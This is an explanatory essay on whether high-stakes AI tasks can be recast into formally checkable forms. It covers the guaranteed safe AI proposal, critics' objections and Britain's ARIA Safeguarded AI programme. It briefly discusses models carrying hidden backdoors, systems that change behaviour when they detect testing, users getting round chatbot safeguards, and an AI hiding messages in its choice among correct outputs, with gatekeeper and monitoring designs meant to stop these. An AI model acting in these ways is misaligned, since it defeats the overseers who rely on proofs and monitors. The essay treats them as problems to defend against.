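# Whether consequential AI tasks can be recast into formally checkable forms

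## What it means to put a task in checkable form

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has stayed niche because it takes far more human labour than programming. Some AI researchers now want to use it much more widely. They propose that AI systems do high-stakes work in a form that a small, well-understood program can check against a written requirement, so that nobody has to trust the system that produced it. Others argue that value judgments and facts about the open world cannot be put into that form, and that the proof covers only the easy part. Following the dispute requires about a dozen terms, most of which can be introduced using a program that sorts a list.

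### From intention to checker

Someone wants a computer to sort lists of numbers. This intention exists in the person's head or in a sentence of English.

A formal specification states what a system or result must satisfy, in a language with exact rules of meaning. For programs, it usually has two parts. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines them as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that relates the output to the input. A sorting program needs almost no precondition, since any list of numbers will do. The postcondition describes the required output but not how to produce it.

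The artefact is the thing that is supposed to meet the specification. Here it is a program, but it may also be a robot's plan or a decision on a benefit claim. A proof shows that the artefact meets the specification through a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proof or result by fixed rules. People mostly write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that holds both statements and proofs and checks them mechanically. The kernel is the core of the proof assistant that does the checking. Recasting a task means restructuring it so that a program can check its result against a formal specification.

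Some tasks can be checked without a proof. For example, a few lines of code can check whether one list is a sorted version of another. A proof is needed when a claim covers many cases at once, such as that a program works on every possible input or that a plan works whatever happens.

### Finding a proof and checking it

The idea of accepting a stranger's work based on a proof is older than today's AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that publishes a safety policy and accepts programs from untrusted sources if each comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof itself, without cryptography or an outside authority, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or how they found the proof.

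This arrangement pays because searching and checking can differ enormously in cost. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a miniature case. Take two statements, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The four cannot all hold together. If they could, a solver (a program that searches for values that make them all hold) could supply the values, and anyone could try them. But a bare "no" gives a reader nothing to check. With two statements, a person can try all four combinations of true and false by hand, but with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

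So the solver supplies a certificate, which is a proof in a compact format. The first step here derives that x is true, citing conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step cites the first together with conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 then fails, so no assignment satisfies all four conditions. Because each step names the conditions and earlier steps it depends on, the checker only has to check the steps in order, even though the solver may have hit millions of dead ends while searching for them. A certificate can still be long, and the checking time grows with its length.

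A checker can also be small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) puts the size at a few hundred lines of human-written code and concludes that people need to understand only those lines, not the system or the proof. The tools and libraries that help generate proofs in Lean run to millions of lines, but *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats them all as untrusted and relies only on the kernel, which checks the proofs. Logicians call this design rule the de Bruijn criterion.

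The same reasoning applies if an AI system replaces the human prover. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for proofs attached to small programs that run inside the Linux operating system. AI tools helped develop the proofs about the checker, but the developers do not rely on the tools for correctness, because Lean checks every proof.

A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance, because the artefact may be fine even though the finder failed to prove it. Philipp therefore attaches no claim to the verdict "not certified".

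### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order for every input list. *Sort*, a chapter of the *Software Foundations* textbooks on program proof, defines a list as in order if it is empty, has one item, or is longer and has every neighbouring pair in order.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies it. The proof takes one line, because the empty list is in order by definition. The checker correctly accepts this proof, which covers infinitely many inputs but is useless to someone who wanted the numbers sorted.

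Adding a second clause fixes this by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items, each appearing the same number of times. The empty list now fails for the input 3, 1, 2, so no proof that it is correct exists, and a sound checker will reject any attempted proof a finder gives it. The second clause is also not enough by itself, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. If the clause did not require each item to appear the same number of times, a program could turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2 and pass.

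Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place in a list that is already in order. *Week 9*, a set of course notes in Lean, proves it correct from two facts about a single insertion. Inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and the result holds the old items plus the new one. The empty list needs no sorting. If the program sorts a list correctly, the two facts guarantee that it also sorts that list with one more item, so it works for lists of any length.

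For plain numbers, the two clauses determine the output completely, because a given collection of numbers has only one sorted order. They do not when patients are sorted by age, since two sixty-year-olds may appear in either order. The clauses also do not limit how long the program takes; *Sort* discusses time and memory but leaves them out of the proof. A program that tried every arrangement until it found a sorted one would meet the same specification, even though twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

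Experienced people miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated testing then found that the empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of AI-written programs that had passed their checkers and found that roughly 9 percent had met specifications that were too weak.

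### Building it right, and building the right thing

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the artefact meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the resulting system meet the need. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, phrase these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?". The program that returns nothing passes verification against the one-clause specification but fails validation.

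No proof can complete validation, because validation compares a specification with what someone has in mind. *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Lahiri gives an example in which the English request is itself ambiguous. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of the repeated number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop that number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact specification and a program that provably meets it, but only the user knows which reading was meant.

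Some checks can increase confidence in a specification without proving it right. One is to write the specification in two different forms and prove them equivalent, as *Sort* does with its definitions of "in order", although both forms can share the same misunderstanding. Another is to try the specification on examples. Lahiri recommends checking that it allows outputs known to be correct and rules out altered versions of them. This test is only as good as the examples and alterations someone thinks to try.

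The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what the people who wanted it intended. Coverage is the share of a task, or of a class of tasks, that the proved property concerns. The two-clause sorting specification has no gap regarding the order of numbers, but it does not cover speed. A proxy is a property that is easier to define or measure than the one that matters and stands in for it. A rule that a robot must keep half a metre from people is a proxy for not hurting them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track the real property well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

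### What a proof rests on

Sorting happens entirely inside the computer, so its specification can refer only to inputs and outputs. A requirement that a robot not injure anyone concerns what happens after the output, so it also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that combine such a model with a safety specification and a verifier. A proof of safety holds only relative to the model, so if the model omits stairs, the proof doesn't show that the robot is safe in a house with stairs.

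The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, specification, models and assumptions. It is long even for pure software. In Philipp's system, untrusted AI agents write all the code and proofs, but the trusted base still includes the Isabelle kernel, the tool that turns Isabelle definitions into runnable code, compilers, the programs that read input files and print verdicts, and human review of the specifications. Philipp found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, some of which falsely reported "no solution". His system locks each specification after review so that the agents cannot weaken it, but he points out that this can lock in a wrong one.

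A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result, so tests can cover only finitely many cases. A sorting program may sort a thousand random lists correctly and still fail on a list of seventy thousand items. A run-time check evaluates the postcondition every time the program is used, but it catches an error only when the error occurs. A proof covers all inputs before the program is run.

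Bounds on the probability of failure fall between tests and proofs, and either method can produce them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, from which they infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. That inference is generous, because the usual statistical rule gives a ceiling of about three failures per million miles at 95 percent confidence, and only if conditions stay the same. Conditions might change, since other drivers could become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

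A bound can also be a theorem about a world model. Suppose a proof shows that, according to the model, a system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that the system will then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 percent, even though the proof is correct.

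### The dispute as an argument

The case for recasting a task has three premises.

1. The task's important requirements can go into a formal specification.
2. A world model can describe the relevant facts, or put safe limits on them.
3. Somebody, or some AI system, can produce the proof at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, people can accept the AI's result once the checker has verified it. "Safe limits" in the second premise means that the model need not predict everything. For example, it may allow for anything a pedestrian could physically do, and the proof must then hold in all of those cases.

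Some sceptics deny premise 1 because they think that values and ordinary language cannot be stated exactly. Their standard example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour the programme, concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Milder sceptics accept that something can be written down but think it will be a proxy for what was intended.

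Those who think the world is too complex or too chaotic to model well enough dispute Premise 2. Human behaviour is the hardest part to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it dubious to assume a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

A practical engineer may accept both of those premises and deny premise 3, because verifying even simple properties of software has required scarce, specialised labour. AI is changing this premise most directly. Using 2025 models, Bursuc and colleagues produced working, proved programs for 82 percent of their tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27 percent in Lean, though most of the tasks needed fewer than a hundred lines.

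Someone who objects that proof covers only the easy part of a task can accept all three premises for that part and deny premise 1 or 2 for the rest, where the serious harm would come from. The premises also apply task by task, so a person can consistently accept them for a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and reject them for the chatbot.

These goals also conflict. Narrowing a requirement until it fits a specification reduces coverage. Widening the model's safe limits to include more possible behavior makes the model easier to defend but the proof harder to get. For example, if a car must be safe against everything a pedestrian could do, staying parked may be the only plan that can be proved safe.

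## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the objections to it

In 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a general case for requiring proofs of safety before powerful AI systems can affect the world. They point out that testers can miss serious failures, and that someone could hide a backdoor in a model so well that finding it without the trigger is cryptographically hard. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

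Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut failures to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports calculating safety from a model of the world, but it is weaker support for formal proof, because bridge engineers rely on calculated safety margins and hardly ever on machine-checked theorems.

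### What counts as guaranteed safe

Definition 3.1 of the paper covers any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It sets three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right value as computing time grows.
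3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is a rule for choosing the next action from what the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if this number lies in a permissible range. For example, if ψ is the probability that a delivery drone flies for a year without hitting anyone, a regulator might require at least 0.9999.

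The model returns a set of probability distributions because a single distribution would require an exact probability that someone walks under the drone. A set allows for many different probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, and the verifier has to account for all of them.

A specification also differs from many of the reward functions developers use to train AI systems because its value has an upper limit. Once a system fully satisfies the specification, further optimisation gains nothing.

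The hardest requirement to confirm is that the model covers every relevant effect. No checker can confirm this, because doing so means comparing the model with the world.

### Degrees of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
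| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges using their intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
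| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | A tool that adapts its inputs to fool the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | The same, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
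| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guaranteed safe AI proposal requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since a small proof checker can verify a proof that no human could read.

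"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a safety specification as mathematical, which seems to exclude human judges and plain-language rules. Definition 3.1 does not require a complete account of what people want. Hand-written rules for limited properties are already routine in automatic control, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region.

The highest level for world models uses no model, because the specification must hold whatever the world is like. The sorting specification belongs at this level because it mentions only inputs and outputs. Builders can mix levels within one system, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it, but a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak model.

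### The claim that proof is the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, both worked on the 2024 paper. A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), they had gone further, arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

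In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, then writes them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. People keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. The programs in use would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. A global standard would require powerful hardware to run only code that has a suitable proof.

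They extend the idea to physical actions through "provable contracts", which are secure devices that check a rule before allowing an action. Without the required proof, a drone would not take off and a DNA synthesiser would not run. Other contracts would control how people may change these rules, for instance by a vote. Their list starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. To show how badly people protect such things now, they mention that the code against unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years, although fixing that did not require a formal proof.

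The word "only" depends on their prediction that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. They may be right, but a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it. The claim about impossible actions also holds only if the proof's premises are true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The theorems were correct but did not cover those properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want to close such gaps by proving properties of the hardware too, down to its physics.

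The 2024 paper is more cautious. It presents guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio of methods and says there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees.

### Symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson published five objections to both papers in 2024. His most basic objection is that proofs concern symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to search part of the lander's computer system for design errors under every legal input. Their check did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from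 about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

He adds that proofs of real-world safety would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were practical, examples would already exist.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems whose safety can be verified, so nobody has to verify existing ones. He argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models and design rules based on those laws. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. This approach works best where designers control the surroundings, so it suits chips, whose makers can choose the materials and seal the package, better than cars, which must operate around pedestrians their makers can't control.

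Other defenders questioned what Dickson meant by a guarantee. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and answered its critics in early 2025, and Agustín Martínez Suñe objected that he allowed for nothing between certainty and a mere estimate. Definition 3.1 allows a proved bound as well as certainty, such as a failure probability of at most one in a million. Dickson had reason to expect a promise of zero risk, though, because Tegmark and Omohundro write about harmful things that an AGI "provably cannot do".

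The world model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. Their guarantee also accounts for the chance of a modelling error at each step, through the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Keeping that bound high over long periods requires a very small ε. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year, so keeping the bound at 99 percent for that year requires an ε of about one in three billion. Supporting that figure by observation alone, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 machine-years without a modelling error. A fleet could collect those machine-years quickly, but the evidence would apply only while conditions stayed the same, a weakness that testing shares. The formula is pessimistic in that it counts every modelling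 error as a failure, though many would do no harm.

### Threats that are too complex to model

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, modellers would not even know whose minds to include, since a user could post its answer anywhere.

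Ammann replied that a safety proof needs only limits that contain every possible outcome (a sound overapproximation), not an exact forecast. For a virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and treat it as dangerous unless the model ruled this out. Some useful gene therapies would also fail this test.

The same method can handle people, whose behaviour Dalrymple and colleagues would model with nondeterminism. Suppose a household robot moves at up to one metre per second and needs half a second to stop. The model allows a person to move in any direction at up to two metres per second. While the robot brakes, it covers at most half a metre and the person at most one metre. If it always starts braking when the gap is 1.5 metres, it will have stopped by the time they can touch. The proof does not depend on predicting what the person will do. However,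 the person can still walk into the stationary robot, and the guarantee does not apply if a child runs at three metres per second.

A speed limit is much easier to specify than a limit on how someone might react to an argument. Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. She does not defend the approach for them, because she considers natural language too open-ended for a formal safety specification. She also thinks the approach suits electricity grids or supply chains better than problems that depend on particular individuals' actions.

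Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's knowledge may remain inside a network that people cannot read, so the argument does not show that anyone would have a model to audit. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might carry out, not just the one working plan an attacker needs.

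### Missing measurements

A model also needs data about initial conditions. Dickson points to a Google project that in 2024 mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. One of the project's researchers thought a map of the entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even with perfect knowledge of physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

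According to Ammann, complete data are critical only for a deterministic model, which must calculate exactly what happens next. A model that has to show only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can start from a range of temperatures. She also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball. The developers did this by adding three springs to the simulation, which made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But they had no certified limit on the simulation's error, so the robot is better evidence that rough models can work than that they can support guarantees.

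She also suggests looking only a short way ahead, using two controllers. An advanced controller, which nobody has to trust, proposes actions. A simpler baseline controller can return the system to safety from certain states, known as recoverable states. At each step, the verifier checks whether the system will still be in a recoverable state after the next two steps. If not, the baseline controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

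Errors in the starting data have little time to grow over two steps. But someone must still establish which states are recoverable, which requires a longer prediction. The method also needs a safe fallback. A drone may be able to land, but no fallback can undo the release of a virus or the publication of a message.

### Whether AI help comes in time

Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification, which he considered harder. He argued that even AI as good as a human expert would only add more experts to problems on which experts had already spent millions of hours. He concluded that major help would come with superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves raised a similar worry, that turning all of an AI's knowledge into readable code might require an AGI.

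Ammann was more optimistic. She expected AI assistants to draft parts of a model, suggest changes, and find surprising consequences that reveal mistakes, while people could still audit the result. She cited progress on miniF2F, a test of formal theorem proving, where scores rose from 26 to 63 percent in one year.

AI proof writing has since advanced much faster than Dickson's conclusion suggests. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a formal-methods specialist was surprised that Claude Code, a coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed a human "project manager". In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude Code, released a mostly machine-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians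 had expected the work to take several years, and that Anthropic says several dozen AI agents did it in 11 days with limited high-level human input. Lean can check the proof, but it can't check Anthropic's account of how the agents produced it.

AI therefore provided major help with proofs before reaching superintelligence. Dickson's doubts about modelling and specification hold up better, because these results barely address them. Fermat's Last Theorem has a precise one-line statement, and proving it requires no world model. The agents did not have to decide what counts as harm or find out how a virus behaves in the body.

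### Which machine the proof describes

Dickson asks how someone buying a DNA synthesiser whose design has been proved safe would know that the machine matches the design and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. A full inspection might mean taking it apart. With an online chatbot, the user cannot even see the machine. He concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

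Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but she agrees that people must also be able to trust the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe devices that detect tampering and erase their own secret keys. The available technology is weaker than these devices. Confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so the machines also need enclosures that prevent or record such attacks.

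Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype from 2026, addresses part of the chatbot problem by letting customers detect whether a company has quietly routed a request to a cheaper model or an intruder has altered the reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties it to a fixed set of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). It then attaches a proof to each reply, which the customer checks against the commitment. Outside evaluators could use the same method to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

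The team tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, or piece of text. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end graphics processor then proves about 110 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take around nine seconds. The proof for that many tokens is nearly 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Checking is therefore slow relative to proving, although it runs on ordinary processors. The overhead was about 72 times the graphics-processor time needed to run the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

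FlashProve has a specification gap of its own. The team used Lean to prove that its method is sound, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean alongside a faster one for daily use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

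Proving that a particular model produced an output also doesn't prove that the output is safe. If the model writes instructions for a weapon, FlashProve can certify that the instructions came from that model.

### Closed domains and open ones

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the sharpest critics of the 2024 paper, attended the workshop where the group drafted it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about and that reality is too complicated and poorly understood for formal verification. He also argued that restricting AI to the role of a tool would be unstable and uncompetitive.

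Ammann largely accepts his point about weights, but says that the proposal does not depend on proving things about large models. Omohundro would place a gatekeeper between the AI and the world, and the gatekeeper would let a solution through only if it came with a proof that it met the specification. He thinks AI of this kind could solve any problem people want solved, but that assumes people can state the problem formally, which many sceptics deny.

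Hatfield-Dodds later objected that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language when arguing that the idea is feasible, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people. Ammann makes both in her response, however, excluding chatbots but also aiming at AI that might be able to model and exploit human psychology.

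To keep such an AI from hiding messages in its output, Ammann would require a proof that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. But many tasks have more than one correct answer. If a list sorted by age includes ten patients of the same age, those patients can appear in about 3.6 million orders, which is enough to encode almost 22 bits of hidden information. Ammann would allow a looser rule that limits the AI's choice among correct answers without removing it.

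Hatfield-Dodds likes the plan to monitor systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because it can reveal that the model no longer fits. His criticism is fair when applied to anyone who claims a guarantee without saying that it depends on a model. He also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. One defender replied that the paper was less than a year old, and that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already funding projects that could test the proposal.

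## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. In early 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to build the kind of system Dalrymple and his colleagues were proposing, and Dalrymple became its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) promised a compelling proof of concept by the programme's end, now set for late 2027. The programme also had a political aim, which Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers".

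### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, describes a gatekeeper, an AI system that stands between other AI systems and the equipment they control. Human experts, with help from advanced AI, write a world model and safety specifications for one field, such as electricity supply. Machine-learning components then propose a plan or controller for the equipment and generate a proof that it meets the specifications. The plan or controller goes into use only if its proof passes a checker, and the gatekeeper continues to monitor it during use.

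ARIA divided the work into three strands. The first would build tools for writing models and checking proofs. In the second, on machine learning, a single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the AI components. In the third, on applications, about ten pilot teams would share £5.4 million, and a little over £8 million would then go to two to four teams. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using the result in its daily work, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

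The candidate fields included power grids, clinical trials, supply chains and railway signals. ARIA wanted problems that were hard because they had many interacting parts, and it ruled out problems that depended on unsolved science, missing measurements or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. These rules exclude Dickson's hardest examples, such as predicting what a new virus does to a body. Power grids fit the rules well, but epidemiology, also on the list, fits less well because infections depend on how people behave.

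### What a proof about a power grid would contain

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one of the pilots. Great Britain will need to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade. If these devices shift their demand at the right moments, they can do the work of several large power plants, but there are too many for one computer to direct. The Oxford team therefore uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn to act together by trial and error. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

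A simplified example, not taken from the project, shows what such a guarantee involves. The British grid runs at 50 hertz. This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

- **World model:** Each second, a fleet of batteries removes half of any deviation from 50 hertz. Unexpected events, such as a power station failing, can then move the frequency by up to 0.2 hertz.
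- **Specification:** The frequency always stays within 0.5 hertz of 50. "Always" belongs to temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens.
- **Certificate:** If the deviation is at most 0.5 hertz now, it will be at most 0.5 hertz a second later.

The certificate is easy to check because the checker has to examine only one step instead of years of operation. If the grid starts at the worst allowed deviation, 0.5 hertz, the batteries cut it to 0.25 and an unexpected event adds at most 0.2, which brings it to 0.45. A grid that starts within the limits therefore never leaves them. But if the loss of a large power station can move the frequency by 0.3 hertz, the worst case becomes 0.55 and the guarantee fails. The checker cannot detect that the 0.2 figure was wrong.

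A neural network does not follow a simple rule such as "remove half", so the checker would have to cover everything the network might do within the limits. Ammann proposes that AI learn certificates for such systems, because certificates can be far easier to check than to find. She also wants specifications that state probabilities. For example, one might cap the chance of a blackout relative to what it would be if the controller did nothing.

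PSAL Oxford lists two key outputs so far: a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power their processors use. Neither is a certificate, but ARIA had not asked the pilots for proofs, which would have come in the next phase. It had asked for test problems, data, hand-written models and a credible route to adoption. A team working on drug supply chains also kept to this brief. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses.

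### The change of course

In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the £18 million machine-learning organisation. By late November it had cancelled the competition, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably fund none of the applicants, because AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools strand.

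In 2026 it also dropped the second phase of physical applications but let the pilots finish their work. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. The applications strand now focused mainly on cybersecurity.

The case for gatekeepers had weakened too. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of giving people access to powerful AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. That helps only if the most dangerous models are not freely available, because people who can get the same model without a gatekeeper can avoid its restrictions. ARIA now considers the hope that companies would withhold such models "falsified". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society harder to attack.

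ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) is a £20 million call for proposals to build working software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. One suggested target is a control system that decides which devices may connect to which others in a private network built on WireGuard, a program that encrypts traffic between devices. Its specification would require that only authorised devices can find and reach what the access policy allows, including after someone replaces a key or withdraws a device's access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that device identities are issued correctly. It would also take the access policy as given, so a verified control system would still let a contractor into the payroll server if the policy mistakenly allowed it.

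ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Under the call, projects could start no earlier than 1 September 2026 and each round of work lasts eight weeks, so results are not yet due. ARIA invites further proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, but only for cybersecurity.

### A retreat, or a response to better AI?

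A sceptic could say that ARIA retreated to tasks that people could always specify. The best evidence is that ARIA's 2024 call left out verified software, which was the main thing ARIA wanted to fund less than two years later. ARIA considered software highly suitable, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification, as it is for a sorting program. But it left software out because its purpose is to change people's view of what is possible, and AI researchers already thought verified software possible and valuable.

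The proofs promised in the new call would also cover only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a machine. This excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software and reading secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even flawless proofs would not prevent most of the losses. ARIA responds that defenders could then concentrate on the other attacks.

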